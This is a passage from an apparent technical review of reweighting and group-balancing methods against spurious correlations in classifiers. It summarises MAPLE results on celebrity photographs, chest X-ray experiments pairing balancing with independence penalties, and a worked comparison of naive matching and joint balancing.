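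Zhou and colleagues also combined MAPLE with an objective that emphasises the examples with the highest loss. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training and 83.3% for weights that equalise the groups. Equal shares were not the best choice, as the learned weights raised the share of blond men from under 1% to about 20% and brought the two groups of women to about 30% each. A practical disadvantage of MAPLE is the computation it requires, since the model has to be retrained as the weights change.

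### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical experiments support balancing when a label and a nuisance attribute both affect the image. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They selected training images so that diagnosis and patient sex were paired the same way in 95% of cases, and reversed the pairing for testing. The table gives the chance, in percent, that the model ranks an X-ray with effusion above one without, where guessing would give 50.

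| Penalty against using sex | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 84 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 85 |
| Mutual information | 85 | 84 |
| Adversarial classifier | 64 | 72 |
| MMD | 49 | 77 |

The distance-correlation penalty makes the part of the representation used for the diagnosis independent of the part used for sex. This independence conflicts with predicting both accurately in the original training data, because diagnosis and sex are related there. Balancing removes the conflict, which fits the theory of Makar and colleagues. But the mutual-information penalty did equally well without balancing, and two of the penalties combined with balancing did worse than balancing alone. A combination of weights and penalty therefore needs testing even when the causal structure is favourable.

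A model can test well even if its representation still encodes the attribute. After balancing alone, a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the diagnostic part of the representation 67% of the time, down from 85%. Adding the distance-correlation penalty reduced this to 54%.

The balancing method also matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) compares discarding examples from the larger classes, sampling the smaller classes more often and giving the smaller classes larger weights. The last two are equivalent on average, yet both can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs when applied to the whole network. Discarding examples can do the same on photographs of birds. Hill and colleagues attribute these drops to the training process rather than to the balanced distribution, because retraining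 only the last layer avoids them. A poor result after reweighting therefore does not by itself show that the weights changed an invariant relationship.

Some methods infer the weights from a model's errors. Hill and colleagues analyse one that weights each example in proportion to exp(−γ p), where p is the model's probability for the correct label. This can implicitly balance the groups, but it also emphasises noisy labels. Suppose a model already predicts the coloured digits' labels from shape alone and correctly gives the likelier label a probability of 0.75. With γ = 2, weighting would lower that label's share of the data from 75% to 52.5%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) cites earlier findings that such methods can fail badly with noisy labels, and instead proposes weights based on attribute labels in a small validation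 set.

### Balancing and matching on the same data

None of these experiments reweights one environment to match the inputs of another, so they do not measure how much naive matching harms trained networks. The review experiment shows that weights can create a dependence strong enough to affect a trained model, and that a penalty suited to the original data can become harmful after reweighting. However, the failure in that experiment involves a dependence between x_inv and a nuisance attribute, not a difference in p(y given x_inv) between environments.

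The earlier binary example, with an agreement rate of 0.1 in environment 2, allows a direct comparison.

| Weights on environment 2 | p(y = 1 given x_inv = 1) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 100% |
| Naive matching to environment 1 | 0.464 | 57% |
| Joint balancing of y and x_spu | 0.75 | 36% |
| Joint balancing of y and x_inv, by mistake | 0.5 | 75% |

Balancing y and x_spu in both environments makes all four inputs equally common in each. The covariates then match as well, and ordinary training on the weighted data gives the invariant predictor. This reduces the effective sample size more than naive matching does, and it requires knowing which feature is spurious. Balancing on the wrong feature removes the invariant relationship entirely and keeps the spurious one, and the resulting weights look better behaved than the correct ones.
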